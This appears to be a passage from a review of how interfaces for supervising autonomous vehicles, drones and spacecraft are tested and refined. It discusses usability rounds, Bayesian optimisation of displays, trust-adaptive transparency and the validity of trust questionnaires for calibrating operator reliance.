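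Next the team builds a prototype, which only needs to be complete enough to answer the question at hand. Sketches can show whether pilots can read a symbol, but not whether they'll notice it under pressure. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Lab and its partners followed this sequence for Smart Sensor, a US defence project to give existing drones an AI system that can carry out surveillance by itself. They had a sample of the system's intelligence reports in November 2021, a wireframe (a bare outline of the screens) in February 2022 and an interactive mock-up in June.

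The team then recruits operators, who should resemble the people who will do the job. Smart Sensor's designers visited groups of between 11 and 33 drone pilots, sensor operators and intelligence analysts. On one visit, they asked 22 analysts for feedback on the wireframe and explored how far they trusted different levels of automation for each task. On another, 33 pilots, sensor operators and analysts commented on the prototype. This work identified tasks that users wanted to keep doing by hand and features that could help them catch the machine's errors. But it consisted largely of interviews, surveys and reactions to designs. An operator experiment would also have to record what people did when the machine was wrong.

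Experimenters record performance, workload and trust. Shively and Fern list the main performance measures in NASA's drone simulations as the pilot's response time and how often and how severely the drone lost its safe distance from other aircraft. Workload matters because pilots may fly equally safely with two displays but find one exhausting. To assess trust, experimenters need to compare the pilot's trust rating with a record of which proposals the pilot accepted and whether they were good. They also ask pilots to explain their choices, since a late turn may come from a confusing symbol, a slow menu or a sensible decision to wait for the controller.

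The reason pilots reject a route determines what to change. If they misread the symbol, the designers redraw it. If they understood the route and rejected it because it was poor, the engineers should fix the avoidance software, and a more persuasive display would make matters worse. A team that looks only at the acceptance rate could easily confuse the two.

The team then tests the new version, repeating some scenarios to see whether the fix worked and adding others to see whether it caused new problems. The team also needs some new operators, because returning operators have had time to get used to the system and may trust it more for that reason alone. In Gould's outline, the cycle ends when the design meets its targets or the team reaches a critical deadline.

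### The US Air Force task manager

AFRL's experimental control station, IMPACT, lets one person direct air, ground and sea vehicles to defend a base. The operator calls a "play", such as air surveillance of a building. Software then recommends a vehicle, plans its route and raises an alert if the vehicle will be late. *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (Frost, Ruff and Behymer, 2022) describes the station's Task Manager, which operators use to track their own tasks and their teammates'.

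In the original design, each task appeared as an icon in a row that showed its priority. A solid circle around the icon meant the task was the operator's own, a dotted circle meant it was a teammate's, and a dash-dot circle meant they shared it. To see the subtasks and which were complete, the operator had to click the icon and open a window.

Twenty-four participants used the display in simulated missions, half with a human teammate and half with an autonomous one. On a five-point scale, they rated it 4.38 for overall look and feel, 4.04 for intuitive icons, 4.46 for showing tasks in the right order of priority, and 4.42 for making the next steps clear. Their comments still identified three problems, and the designers changed the display to address each one. The ratings alone might not have led to these changes.

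| What participants wanted to see | Original design | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Progress on each task | Subtasks in a separate window | A bar under each icon, with one section per subtask and shading for completed ones |
| Which plays belong to which task | No strong visual link | One colour for each task and all its plays |
| Who has which task | Line style of the circle | Separate columns for the operator's own, shared and teammates' tasks |

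Participants disagreed about whether the screen should show their teammates' tasks, but they all valued being able to look them up. The redesign therefore hides the columns showing those tasks until the operator asks for them. In larger teams, the columns also let the operator see which teammate has a task, while a dotted circle could show only that some teammate had it.

A better specification might not have prevented the main fault. The designers had always intended the Task Manager to summarise completion status, and the original version did make that information available, but only after a click. It took people working under time pressure to show that this was a click too many. With hindsight, it is easy to require that the operator see progress without clicking, but a designer who wrote such a rule for every item would soon fill the screen. Observing the interface in use is a good way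 to find out which items deserve the space.

The redesign is weaker evidence than the diagnosis. Frost and colleagues expected operators to perform better with the new version and to prefer it, but they had not yet completed the round by testing it. The ratings they report are also of the tool, not of trust in the autonomous teammate. A visible progress bar might help an operator notice that the teammate has stalled, and so trust it less at the right moment, but this needs an experiment. Work on the wider station continued. In *Interface Design to Support Transfer of Tactical Control (ToTC) in Distributed Teams*, Oldham, Ruff and colleagues (2024) developed three more interfaces for passing control of vehicles between teams and assessed their usability.

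### Early prototypes for spacecraft

Hobbs and colleagues recommend testing a spacecraft's operator interface early in prototype development, when the results can still influence the whole autonomous system. They want designers to use these tests to work out how operators should set limits on what the spacecraft may decide, and how operators and the spacecraft should hand tasks to each other. The tests would also measure situation awareness and workload. Operators can later train in the same test facility to learn what the spacecraft normally does and where its limits lie.

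Hobbs and colleagues' own satellite is a good example of what an operator experiment might examine. A neural network had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. About 1,250 seconds into one test in orbit, the satellite correctly turned to avoid the Sun, which took it too far from the target to meet the pointing requirement. An operator who saw only the pointing error could reasonably have taken this for a failure and intervened. The team also had a "watchdog", a program that predicts when the network will stop meeting its requirements. On the flight data, its prediction began to fall at about 900 seconds, which would give an operator nearly six minutes' notice. Designers would still have to decide how to show that warning without making the operator distrust a correct manoeuvre.

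Hobbs and colleagues do not report an experiment on that question. The tests they count were of the controller, and include thousands of simulations, ten runs on the flight processor and eight with more of the satellite's hardware. These tests showed that commands were coming too often for the satellite to settle between manoeuvres, and exposed an error in how the software calculated those commands. It is reasonable to expect similar benefits from testing the interface early, but this is an argument by analogy.

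### How many operators a round needs

Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, give a simple way to estimate how much a round will reveal. Let p be the probability that a test with one user reveals a given problem. The chance that one user's session misses it is 1 − p, and if users are independent, the chance that n sessions all miss it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The expected share of problems found is therefore

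share found = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Nielsen and Landauer fitted this formula to data from 11 interfaces, five tested by users and six inspected by evaluators. The average p was 0.31. At that value, five users find about 84% of the problems, which is the basis for the popular advice to test with five people.

| Chance that one session reveals the problem | Share found by five operators | Operators needed to find 90% |
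|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 84% | 7 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 45 |
| 0.005 | 2.5% | 460 |

The value of p varied widely around the average. For a large office package, it was only 0.12, so five users would have found less than half of the problems. Fifteen users found 145 problems in that package, 76 of which were each found by only one user, which suggests that more remained. None of the 11 interfaces controlled an autonomous system, so there is little reason to assume that p would be 0.31 for a drone interface.

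Problems within one interface also differ in p. Suppose half of them have a p of 0.57 and half a p of 0.05. The average is still 0.31, but five operators will find almost all of the obvious half and only 23% of the rest, or about 61% overall. Problems are therefore harder to find in later rounds, because the team has fixed the obvious ones and those that remain have a low p. If five operators find nothing in a late round, that is only weak evidence that the design is sound, since even a problem that would trouble one operator in five has a 33% chance of being missed.

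Interface problems that appear only when the autonomy fails are much harder to find, because an operator must encounter a failure before anyone can see how they handle it. If a sensor fault occurs in one session out of 100, and half of all operators would misread the display during a fault, then p is 0.005, as in the table's last row. If the experimenters stage the fault in every session, p rises to 0.5 and five operators have a 97% chance of revealing the problem. Overtrust is especially likely to stay hidden without staged failures, because a pilot who accepts every route without checking looks like an excellent operator until a route is bad.

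However, staging repeated faults will make operators more watchful than they would be in service, so their later responses and trust ratings will be less typical. An operator's response to the first unexpected fault is the most informative, and experimenters can observe it only once per operator.

Nielsen and Landauer also explain that several small rounds of testing can be better than one large one, because fixing problems often introduces new ones and exhaustive testing of an early version is therefore wasteful. In their example of a medium-large software project, where a test cost $3,000 to set up and $1,000 for each user, the ratio of benefits to costs was highest at about three users. When they added $20,000 for building each new version, it was highest at about seven. A new version of a drone simulator may cost far more than that, which would favour fewer, larger rounds.

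### Small panels, familiar scenarios and piecemeal changes

One fair criticism is that many of these experiments use only a handful of experts. NASA (2020), for instance, used nine active-duty drone pilots to look for changes to avoidance displays and alerts for drones with smaller, shorter-range sensors. If all nine pilots respond correctly, the true failure rate could still be as high as 28%, at 95% confidence. *Iterative Usability Testing as Continuous Feedback* reasonably argues that the right number of users depends on whether the test is meant to guide the next version or to test a hypothesis. Nine pilots can reveal that a symbol is confusing, and the designers can fix it without knowing exactly how many pilots it would confuse. But a team that refines its design with small panels still needs a larger test at the end to show that the finished display is safe.

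According to the study of uncrewed boats, operators with a background in driving, aviation or seafaring adapt faster when the controls follow familiar conventions. A panel of experienced pilots may therefore favour a cockpit-like design, even if many future supervisors will never have flown. Adding more pilots would not correct this bias, but recruiting some newcomers in each round would help to expose it.

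A team can also fit the design too closely to its test scenarios. If every round uses the same 12 encounters, the designers will gradually remove whatever causes trouble in those 12, and the operators' trust will reflect how the system performs in them. The usual remedy is to hold some scenarios back until the end, but this works only if they differ from the others. A team that has overlooked a type of failure will leave it out of both sets, so someone outside the team should write some of the reserved scenarios, preferably from a hazard analysis. Even then, the results apply only to the equipment tested. NASA needed its new experiment because a drone with a shorter-range sensor gives the pilot less warning.

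Some managers worry that repeated experiments will delay the project. *The Iterative Design of a New Text Editor* (1985) reports no adverse effect on the schedule. That is reassuring for software, where a change may take an afternoon, but much less so when a change to the screen requires new data from a radar.

Piecemeal change is a more serious problem. One round might add a red border for urgent tasks, the next might use red for a lost radio link, and a third might add a pop-up to explain the difference. Each change may help with the problem that prompted it, but the interface as a whole becomes harder to learn and predict. Gould's fourth principle, integrated design, addresses this by requiring the interface, help system, manuals and training to be developed together under a single authority. The Task Manager's new colours follow this approach. Plays in IMPACT already had their own colours,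 and Frost and colleagues gave those colours a new meaning across all the displays instead of adding another code.

Roboticists have a more formal method, Coactive Design. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes it as a cycle of identifying what person and machine need from each other, choosing and building changes, and evaluating the result. The paper notes that Team IHMC used this method to develop the operator interface for its robot in the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge. The designers record these needs in charts to help keep the robot observable, predictable and directable. Before a team changes an alert, it can use the charts to find other tasks that depend on that alert. The charts are in effect a specification, which the team has to revise along with the interface after every round.

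## The case for adjusting the interface continually to each operator

A design team normally ends up with one interface for everybody, however many rounds of refinement it runs. If operators want different things, the team has to side with some of them or find a compromise, as Frost and colleagues did when participants disagreed about seeing their teammates' tasks. Advocates of continual adjustment would instead have software choose a display for each operator, based on that person's ratings or behaviour.

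A compromise works badly when preferences are split. If half of all operators want a planned route drawn at 20% opacity and the other half want it solid, 60% may suit nobody. Specialists disagree too. In *OptiCarVis*, Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025) asked eight researchers and engineers who work on car interfaces to design a windscreen display for an automated car. One made the predicted paths of other vehicles solid and another set them to 31% opacity, and the specialists found it hard to settle on a design for all users.

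An automatic method needs only the operator's reactions, not a designer, so it could keep adjusting the display for as long as the operator uses the system. Operators could also set up their own displays. Jansen and colleagues describe earlier research in which drivers who arranged their own dashboard icons judged the result safer and more usable than a standard layout. But people make mistakes, such as overlapping symbols or choosing colours with too little contrast, and they may not know what they will want once they are used to the system.

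### Fitting a display once or changing it during operation

Software can fit a display to one operator and then leave it alone. The operator learns a single layout, and engineers can inspect it before anyone relies on it. Software can also keep changing the display during operation. For instance, if a drone pilot has accepted ten routes in a row within a second of seeing each one, the software might add the radar data behind the eleventh. A display fixed in advance cannot respond to such a lapse. But continual adjustment means that the pilot has to work with a changing screen and engineers have to check the rule that changes it.

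Most of the experiments concern fitting the interface to its user, and many of their participants were passengers who could rate a display but not override the vehicle. The results therefore apply only partly to operators.

### How Bayesian optimisation fits a display to one person

The usual method is multi-objective Bayesian optimisation, which searches for good designs when each test is slow and several goals matter at once. Designers first describe the display as a list of numbers, called design parameters. OptiCarVis has 16. Seven of them turn parts of the display on or off, including the car's planned path, icons for what pedestrians will probably do, and outlines of cars hidden behind buildings. The other nine set size and opacity. Jansen and colleagues fixed the colours and positions, partly to stop the software from placing one symbol over another.

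Next, a person tries a design and rates it. If x is the list of parameters and y the list of ratings, then

y = f(x)

where f is unknown and differs from person to person. In OptiCarVis, y has six entries: trust, predictability, perceived safety, acceptance, visual appeal and mental demand. The software rescales them all to run from −1 to 1 and reverses mental demand, so that higher is always better. People can also rank designs instead of scoring them. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) reports that all the feedback interfaces it compared improved measured quality in a text-summarising task.

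The software needs a few ratings before it can make useful predictions, so it starts with designs spread across the range of possibilities. It then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar designs will get similar ratings. For any untried design, the model predicts a rating and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction, which increases the more the design differs from those the person has already rated.

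To choose the next design, the software must compare designs that are good at different things. It uses the Pareto front, which is the set of designs that no other design beats. One design beats another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

| Design | Trust | Low mental demand | On the Pareto front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | Yes |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | Yes |
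| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | No, because A is better on both |

The software measures the front by the area of score combinations that at least one design equals or beats. Measured from the worst possible score of −1 on each scale, A and B together cover an area of 2.57. If an untried design D scored 0.5 on both objectives, it would join the front and add 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 to that area. With six objectives, the software measures a six-dimensional volume in the same way.

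D's scores are predictions, so the software averages the gain over all the scores that are possible under the model, and picks the design with the largest average gain. It may pick a design with a mediocre predicted score if that prediction is very uncertain, because the design might turn out to be excellent. The search therefore alternates between refining designs that the person liked and trying unfamiliar ones. After each new rating, the software updates the model and chooses again. The search ends with a front, which may contain several designs, so someone still has to pick one.

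### The OptiCarVis experiment

Jansen and colleagues recruited 117 people in the United States and divided them into six groups. The participants used their own computers to watch a simulated automated car drive through a town.

| How the display was chosen | People | Short rides before the final drive |
|---|---|---|
| No display | 21 | None |
| Average of the eight specialists' designs | 19 | None |
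| Participant's own design | 19 | None, but up to 8 minutes of designing |
| Optimised from a random start | 18 | 15 |
| Optimised from the specialists' average | 22 | 10 |
| Optimised from the participant's own design | 18 | 10 |

Each short ride lasted 33 seconds, and participants in the optimised groups rated the display after every one. The search stopped early for the 12 people who gave perfect scores on everything. All six groups finished with a three-minute drive on a new route.

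On a scale from 1 to 5, mean trust was 3.94 in the group that started from random designs and 3.95 in the group that started from the specialists' average. Both were significantly higher than the 3.04 among people who saw the specialists' average itself. But neither of the first two groups trusted the car significantly more than people who saw no display or designed their own. The third optimised group, which started from its own designs, did not differ significantly in trust from any other group. The three optimised groups did not differ from one another on any of the six objectives.

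Jansen and colleagues' results support the claim that the optimised designs increased trust compared with the specialists' design, but not compared with participants' own designs. In their introduction, however, they write that the optimised designs increased trust, usefulness and satisfaction compared with both. Acceptance, which combines usefulness and satisfaction, did not differ significantly between groups (p = 0.073), as they acknowledge in their conclusion. With about 20 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, so the non-significant results do not show that optimisation fails to increase trust.

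Optimisation did better on other measures. People who had designed their own display rated perceived safety at −0.70 on average, on a scale from −3 to 3, while the three optimised groups averaged between 0.74 and 1.32. Mental demand was also significantly lower in all three optimised groups than in either the group using the specialists' design or the group using their own.

### Other explanations for the gain in trust

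The specialists' average was a weak baseline because nobody had chosen that combination of settings, although the specialists reviewed it and found it acceptable. The optimised displays often had many elements switched off. If people trusted the car more because the screen was less cluttered, a team could have found this in one round of tests with a panel and given everybody the simpler display. Jansen and colleagues did not include a display refined in this way, so their experiment cannot show whether fitting the display to each person is better than ordinary refinement.

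The optimised groups also had more time with the car, which may by itself have raised their trust. The group that started from random designs spent about 11 minutes watching the car drive, compared with three minutes for the group with the specialists' average. People who designed their own display spent up to 12 minutes on the task, and their trust was not significantly lower than in the optimised groups, which fits this explanation. But they felt much less safe than the optimised groups did, which extra time cannot easily explain.

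The ratings that Jansen and colleagues compared also favour the optimised groups. For these groups they used the ratings of designs on each person's Pareto front, whereas people in the other groups had rated only one display. Choosing the best of several ratings raises the average even when nothing has improved. If every design suited a person equally well, but their trust ratings varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the highest of 15 ratings would be about 0.5 points above their true average. The bias in OptiCarVis was probably smaller, because a design could reach the front through any of six objectives. Participants with several designs on their front also counted more than once in the statistical tests, which can make differences look more certain than they are.

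It is also unclear how much the statistical model contributed. Even a linear model of 16 parameters has 17 unknowns, too many to estimate from 15 ratings without further assumptions. The smoothness assumption helps, and the software can find a good design without estimating the effect of every parameter. But some of the improvement may have come from giving people many designs to choose from. A control group that rated 15 random designs and kept the best would have shown how much.

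The most serious limitation is that the experiment could not test calibration, that is, whether changes in trust made it more appropriate. The display always marked every relevant object correctly, although Jansen and colleagues told participants only that the car "attempts to assess the situation", to suggest that it might make mistakes. Participants could not intervene, so they had no opportunity to rely on the car when it was right or override it when it was wrong.

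The optimiser was also built to maximise the trust rating. It would therefore try to raise every operator's trust, including that of operators above the diagonal on Lee and See's plot of trust against capability, who already trust the system more than its capability warrants. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (Colley, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which drivers trusted the automation less when a display showed its uncertainty, but took control sooner. An optimiser that maximises trust might remove that display. One participant in OptiCarVis was more comfortable with a display that revealed little of the car's reasoning, but that comfort could be dangerous for someone who has to catch the car's mistakes.

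Designers could keep the method but change the objective. They could stage errors during the short rides and have the software maximise the share of the system's actions that participants correctly accept or override. Each ride would yield only a few decisions, so this would take many more rides, and participants would soon learn to expect errors.

### Do people need different displays?

In *Fly Away*, Meinhardt, Schramm and colleagues (2025) used the same method on the display of a simulated automated air taxi. Forty people wore virtual-reality headsets, and half also sat in a chair that moved with the aircraft. Each person took up to 30 flights of 30 seconds while the software adjusted 12 parameters. The resulting designs varied widely. For example, among people without the moving chair, the middle half of preferred settings for the length of the aircraft's path on the map ranged from 25%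 to 98% of the maximum. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that one display for everyone may not work well.

Such variation does not by itself show that passengers have different preferences, because the software would also finish with a different path length for each of them by chance if they did not care about the length. To show a real preference, the software would have to reach roughly the same design when the same person repeated the process. Another good test would be to have people rate their own fitted display and a stranger's without knowing which was which. Ratings in the air-taxi study were already high at the start, and Meinhardt and colleagues suggest that participants found almost any display sufficient. They advise designers to provide enough information before fine-tuning details.

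The objectives also conflicted less than the method allows for. Ratings of trust and understanding had a correlation of 0.80, and the 40 people produced only 90 Pareto-optimal designs. The moving chair made a much larger difference to trust, which averaged 4.14 without motion and 3.21 with it, even though both groups had optimised displays. Software that adjusts a display while the operator sits in an office chair may therefore be fitting it to a level of trust that the operator will not have in the real vehicle.

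In *Improving External Communication of Automated Vehicles Using Bayesian Optimization* (Colley, Jansen and colleagues, 2025), 37 people crossed a virtual road 20 times while automated cars signalled that they were stopping. The software adjusted nine parameters, including the colour, size and flashing rate of a light panel and the volume of a spoken "Stopping". Perceived safety rose over the rounds, while trust rose less. The best designs were fairly similar across people, which is partial evidence against the need to adjust the interface to each person. These designs had a large panel, often in a colour close to cyan, flashing about three times a second, with a loud voice. Colley and colleagues suggest these settings as a common starting point for personal adjustment.

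The similarity may come partly from the procedure, since everyone began with the same five designs. For 34 of the 37 people, at least one of those five ended up on the Pareto front, so a small, well-chosen set of ready-made designs can satisfy many people before any personal optimisation begins. If signals on the outside of cars share a common design, pedestrians also need to learn it only once.

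*ProVoice* (Susak, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared learning a person's preference with asking about it in advance. Nineteen people drove a virtual car while a voice assistant helped them find parking. The main parameter was the assistant's level of autonomy, which ranged from leaving the task to the driver to changing the route without asking. In one block of drives, the software learned this level from ratings. In another, a personality questionnaire fixed it beforehand, and the software optimised only the alert volume, the dashboard glow and the visibility of a symbol.

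Ratings of predictability and usefulness were high from the first drives when the level was fixed, but started lower and improved more when it was learned. A short questionnaire therefore seems to have saved several rounds of trial and error. But it gave 14 of the 19 people the same level, at which the assistant acts unless the driver objects, so using that level for everyone might have worked nearly as well. Susak and colleagues did not measure trust.

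They also acknowledge that participants may have expected the assistant to improve and rated it accordingly, and that the study included no comparison with random designs. Four drivers said they had concentrated so much on the voice and alert that they missed the changes on the dashboard. These drivers' ratings were poor evidence about the glow or the symbol, but the software would still have used them to adjust both.

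### Continuing to optimise over several days

In a three-day study, Colley and colleagues compared continuing to fit a display with leaving a fitted display alone. The 74 participants first went through the OptiCarVis procedure. Those with a display then either kept it unchanged or had the optimiser run one more round on each of the next two days. In the group with continued optimisation, mean trust rose from 4.3 on the first day to 4.5 on the second and 4.7 on the third. Colley and colleagues conclude that the benefits are consistent only while optimisation continues.

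The study does not establish this conclusion for trust, though continued optimisation may have increased it. Trust was significantly higher in the continuing group, but that comparison averages all three days, including the first, before the two groups were treated differently. The relevant test is whether trust changed differently in the two groups over time, and it was not significant (F(2, 130) = 2.56, p ≈ 0.08).

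The evidence is better for ratings of mental demand, perceived safety, visual appeal and usefulness, which did develop differently in the two groups. People who kept the same display found it less attractive and less useful over the days, but their perceived safety stayed almost level. These measures are all opinions, and some of the improvement came almost entirely between the first and second days, which Colley and colleagues describe as similar to a novelty effect. A drone supervisor might reasonably accept a display that becomes a little dull if it stays familiar.

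### Changing the display during the task

Earlier research in control engineering treats the operator's trust as something to estimate and regulate. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) varied transparency, which is how much the interface shows about what the system is doing, why, what it expects and how sure it is. They aimed to improve decisions, which sometimes meant reducing trust.

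Participants in their online experiment searched 15 buildings for gunmen with help from a robot that was right 70% of the time. Before entering each building, they chose light armour, in which a search took 3 seconds, or heavy armour, in which it took 7. Participants wearing light armour lost another 20 seconds if they met gunmen. Half the buildings contained gunmen. The table shows the expected search time for somebody who knows only the robot's report.

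| Robot's report | Chance of gunmen | Light armour | Heavy armour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gunmen | 30% | 9 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Gunmen | 70% | 17 seconds | 7 seconds |

The robot recommended light armour when it detected no gunmen and heavy armour when it did. Someone who always followed this advice would therefore average 8 seconds per building, which is worse than the 7 seconds they would average by ignoring the robot and always wearing heavy armour. To do better, participants needed a way to recognise the robot's mistakes.

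At low transparency, the robot gave only its report and recommendation. At medium transparency, it added a bar showing how much danger its sensors detected, and at high transparency, it also showed seven thermal images from inside the building. The images helped participants catch errors but took time to study.

Akash and colleagues used data from 196 people to build a model with two hidden quantities, trust and workload, each either high or low. The software estimates trust from whether the participant accepts the robot's advice, and workload from how long the decision takes. In the fitted model, people with high trust reject advice only 2.1% of the time, and people with low trust reject it 99.7% of the time. The model starts with an 87% chance that trust is high. If the participant rejects the advice, and one ignores the possibility that trust has changed in the meantime, that chance becomes

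(0.871 × 0.0213) / (0.871 × 0.0213 + 0.129 × 0.997) ≈ 0.13

The software then chooses the level of transparency with the best expected result, using a weight ζ between 0 and 1:

reward = ζ × (reward for decisions) + (1 − ζ) × (reward for speed)

When ζ was 0.50, the software never showed the thermal images, because they took too much time. When ζ was 0.91 or 0.95, it showed them if trust was very probably high, so that participants would check the advice before following it. This approach is much closer to calibration than maximising a trust rating, because trust matters only for the decisions it leads to.

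In two further experiments with 197 people after exclusions, always showing the images led to the best decisions, while never showing them allowed much faster ones. The adaptive displays produced intermediate results, and designers could adjust the balance between decision quality and speed by changing ζ. But a display that showed the images at random for half of the buildings would also be expected to produce intermediate results. The experiments did not include such a display, so they do not show that estimating trust helped.

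The model also defines trust very narrowly. Its measure of trust predicts almost perfectly whether a person accepts or rejects the robot's advice, so it is nearly the same as reliance, meaning whether the person has just agreed with the robot. A participant who rejects one piece of advice after seeing a clear thermal image may still trust the robot in general. Akash and colleagues also fitted one model to all participants, so their software responds to changes in a person's behaviour but assumes that everyone responds to transparency in the same way. They note that they built the model from missions with fixed transparency, and that sudden changes in transparency between buildings may have effects of their own.

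A display can also adapt to the surroundings rather than to the operator's state. In *VLM-driven Risk-Adaptive HUD Interactions for Trust Calibration in Automated Driving*, Ren, Zheng and Colley (2026) used an AI model that interprets images to judge how risky a road scene was and adjust the windscreen display to match. Twenty-two people compared two fixed displays with two adaptive ones. In one adaptive display, the model chose the settings directly from the scene, and in the other it labelled the risks first. The version with labels led to higher trust and perceived safety and lower mental demand than the direct version. This finding is useful for designing an adaptive display, but it doesn't show that adaptive displays are better than fixed ones, because the reported advantage is over the other adaptive version. Ren and colleagues present their display as a way to calibrate trust, but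 higher trust alone doesn't show that it does so.

Any display that adds and removes information automatically also makes a blank space harder to interpret. Some participants in OptiCarVis were concerned when the blue spheres marking the coverage of outside sensors disappeared. The software had switched them off as part of a new design, but a passenger could reasonably have thought the car had lost the connection. On a drone pilot's screen, a missing aircraft symbol could mean that no aircraft is there, that the radar has failed or that the software has hidden the symbol as unnecessary. An adaptive display has to show which explanation applies, and safety-critical symbols may have to stay outside the software's control.

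## How trust and its calibration are measured

Specifying an interface and refining one both depend on measuring trust. Vinod and colleagues use a questionnaire to determine k, the operator's level of trust, before they compute a display. Teams that refine a display compare trust ratings between versions, and the optimiser in OptiCarVis chose designs partly to raise those ratings. If the ratings reflect something other than trust, such as familiarity or a tidy screen, designers who follow them will improve that instead.

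Researchers disagree about whether the available measures of trust and its calibration are good enough. In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) observe that trust is a routine design goal even though it may not predict reliance perfectly. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) found 30 measures in use. The most common was a scale the experimenters had created themselves, often with a single question. In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) surveyed 96 papers on attempts to calibrate trust, none of which included a field study, and concluded that the measurement often limited how the results could be interpreted. *Designing for Trust* (2023) describes only a first attempt to identify suitable metrics for autonomous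 systems on complex operational missions.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, argue that a study that records only behaviour does not measure trust. That is correct if trust is an attitude. But accidents come from behaviour, so a design team may reasonably care more about whether pilots accept bad routes than about their attitude to the system. The team still needs to know that attitude, because the right remedy depends on why pilots accepted a bad route.

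### Trust questionnaires

The best-known questionnaire dates from a US Air Force project. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) reported the work, which appeared in a journal in 2000. People rate the questionnaire's 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system", and seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable". To get a single score, researchers usually subtract each distrust rating from eight and average all 12 numbers.

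The scale is popular, but its development is poorly documented. Experts who reviewed it for George Mason University's database of human–robot interaction scales point out that its developers tested single words and did not report how they turned them into statements. It is unclear whether they tested the statements. Gutzwiller and colleagues found that the original scale is skewed towards positive ratings, and that at least 100 reports had used it unaltered. The skew does limited harm when a team compares two versions of a display, because it affects both, but it is a much bigger problem when the team asks whether trust is too high.

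Another problem is that combining the 12 statements into a single score assumes they measure one attitude running from distrust to trust. Scharowski and colleagues tested this by showing 1,485 people in the United States two videos each, one of an automated car and one of a chatbot. One system worked well and the other badly. The bad car apparently failed to slow for a pedestrian, and the bad chatbot said the sky was brown. A statistical model with one underlying factor fitted the answers poorly. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted better, although one index of error, which should have been below 0.06, only fell from 0.157 to 0.103. The trust and distrust scores had a correlation of −0.70, so people who trusted a system more usually distrusted it less, but there were many exceptions.

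Scharowski and colleagues therefore recommend reporting trust and distrust separately. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) also argues against adding reversed distrust ratings to trust ratings, because this mixes two different things. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) found the same two factors but are less sure what they mean. The split may come from the wording, since people may answer negative statements differently whatever the subject. McGrath and colleagues still consider the overall score fit for use.

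A design team can report both scores without settling that question, and should have good reason to, because combining them can obscure changes in each. Suppose a new display shows the drone pilot how uncertain the radar is. The average trust rating rises from 4 to 5 because the pilots understand the system better, and the average distrust rating rises from 3 to 4 because they now know when to be careful. The combined score moves only from 4.42 to 4.58, so a team that looked only at that score would conclude that the display had almost no effect.

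The last of the 12 statements, "I am familiar with the system", complicates comparisons between rounds. McGrath and colleagues found that it correlated only weakly with the rest of the scale (0.33 to 0.39). If a returning pilot's familiarity rating rises from 2 to 6 and every other answer stays the same, the pilot's overall average rises by a third of a point. If the team scores the seven trust statements separately, as Scharowski and colleagues advise, the same change adds more than half a point to the trust average. The team should report the familiarity item separately.

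McGrath and colleagues also produced a three-item short form, which drops the familiarity item. People rate whether they are confident in the system, whether it is reliable and whether they can trust it. In one test, 182 people read a short account of an AI assistant that recommends phone plans. Scores on the short form averaged 5.22 among those who read that its past advice was good and 2.66 among those who read that it was bad. Other participants completed the full scale, and their averages were 5.05 and 3.45. The short form was therefore at least as sensitive, and it takes only a few seconds to complete.

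The short form contains no distrust items, so it cannot show that a pilot has become both more confident and more wary. Nobody in these tests actually used the assistant. The scores strongly predicted whether people said they would follow its recommendation, which is unsurprising because "I can trust the AI assistant" and "I would follow the system's recommendation" are very similar statements. McGrath and colleagues call for tests against actual behaviour. For now, it makes sense to use the short form in breaks between scenarios and the full scale at the end of a session.

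A team should keep the wording of its chosen scale fixed across rounds. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications alter the statements, for instance by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence", and warn that such terms affect how people judge a technology.

### Deciding whether a score is too high

If pilots rate their trust in a system at an average of 4.9 out of 7, the score doesn't show whether they trust it too much. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) try to provide a way to interpret scores on another questionnaire, the Human-Computer Trust Scale. Its nine items, each rated from 1 to 5, measure people's general readiness to trust a technology, often before they have used it.

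Beltrão and colleagues combined two surveys about face recognition, one on its use by the police (711 people) and one on its use for payments (227 people). Participants watched a short video, filled in the questionnaire and then chose one of seven descriptions of their trust, from "I completely do not trust it" to "I trust it completely". The researchers merged neighbouring descriptions until they had four groups whose scores differed significantly in both surveys. They treated the least and most trusting groups as signs of undertrust and overtrust respectively, and set the score limits for each using the confidence intervals around those groups' average scores.

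| Score (1 to 5) | Proposed interpretation |
|---|---|
| 2.30 or less | Undertrust |
| 2.31 to 3.60 | Adequate |
| 3.61 or more | Overtrust |

The weakness of these ranges is that they don't depend on the system's capability. A score of 3.8 counts as overtrust even if the system is almost perfect, and a score of 3.4 counts as adequate trust even if the system is very poor. Beltrão and colleagues chose in advance to treat moderate trust as appropriate, and they say the ranges are a starting point for interpretation and should not serve as a norm.

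The limits also separate individuals poorly, because a confidence interval around an average doesn't show how widely people differ. In the police survey, the most trusting group averaged 3.68, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. If the scores were normally distributed, more than four in ten of its members would fall below 3.61 and count as having adequate trust.

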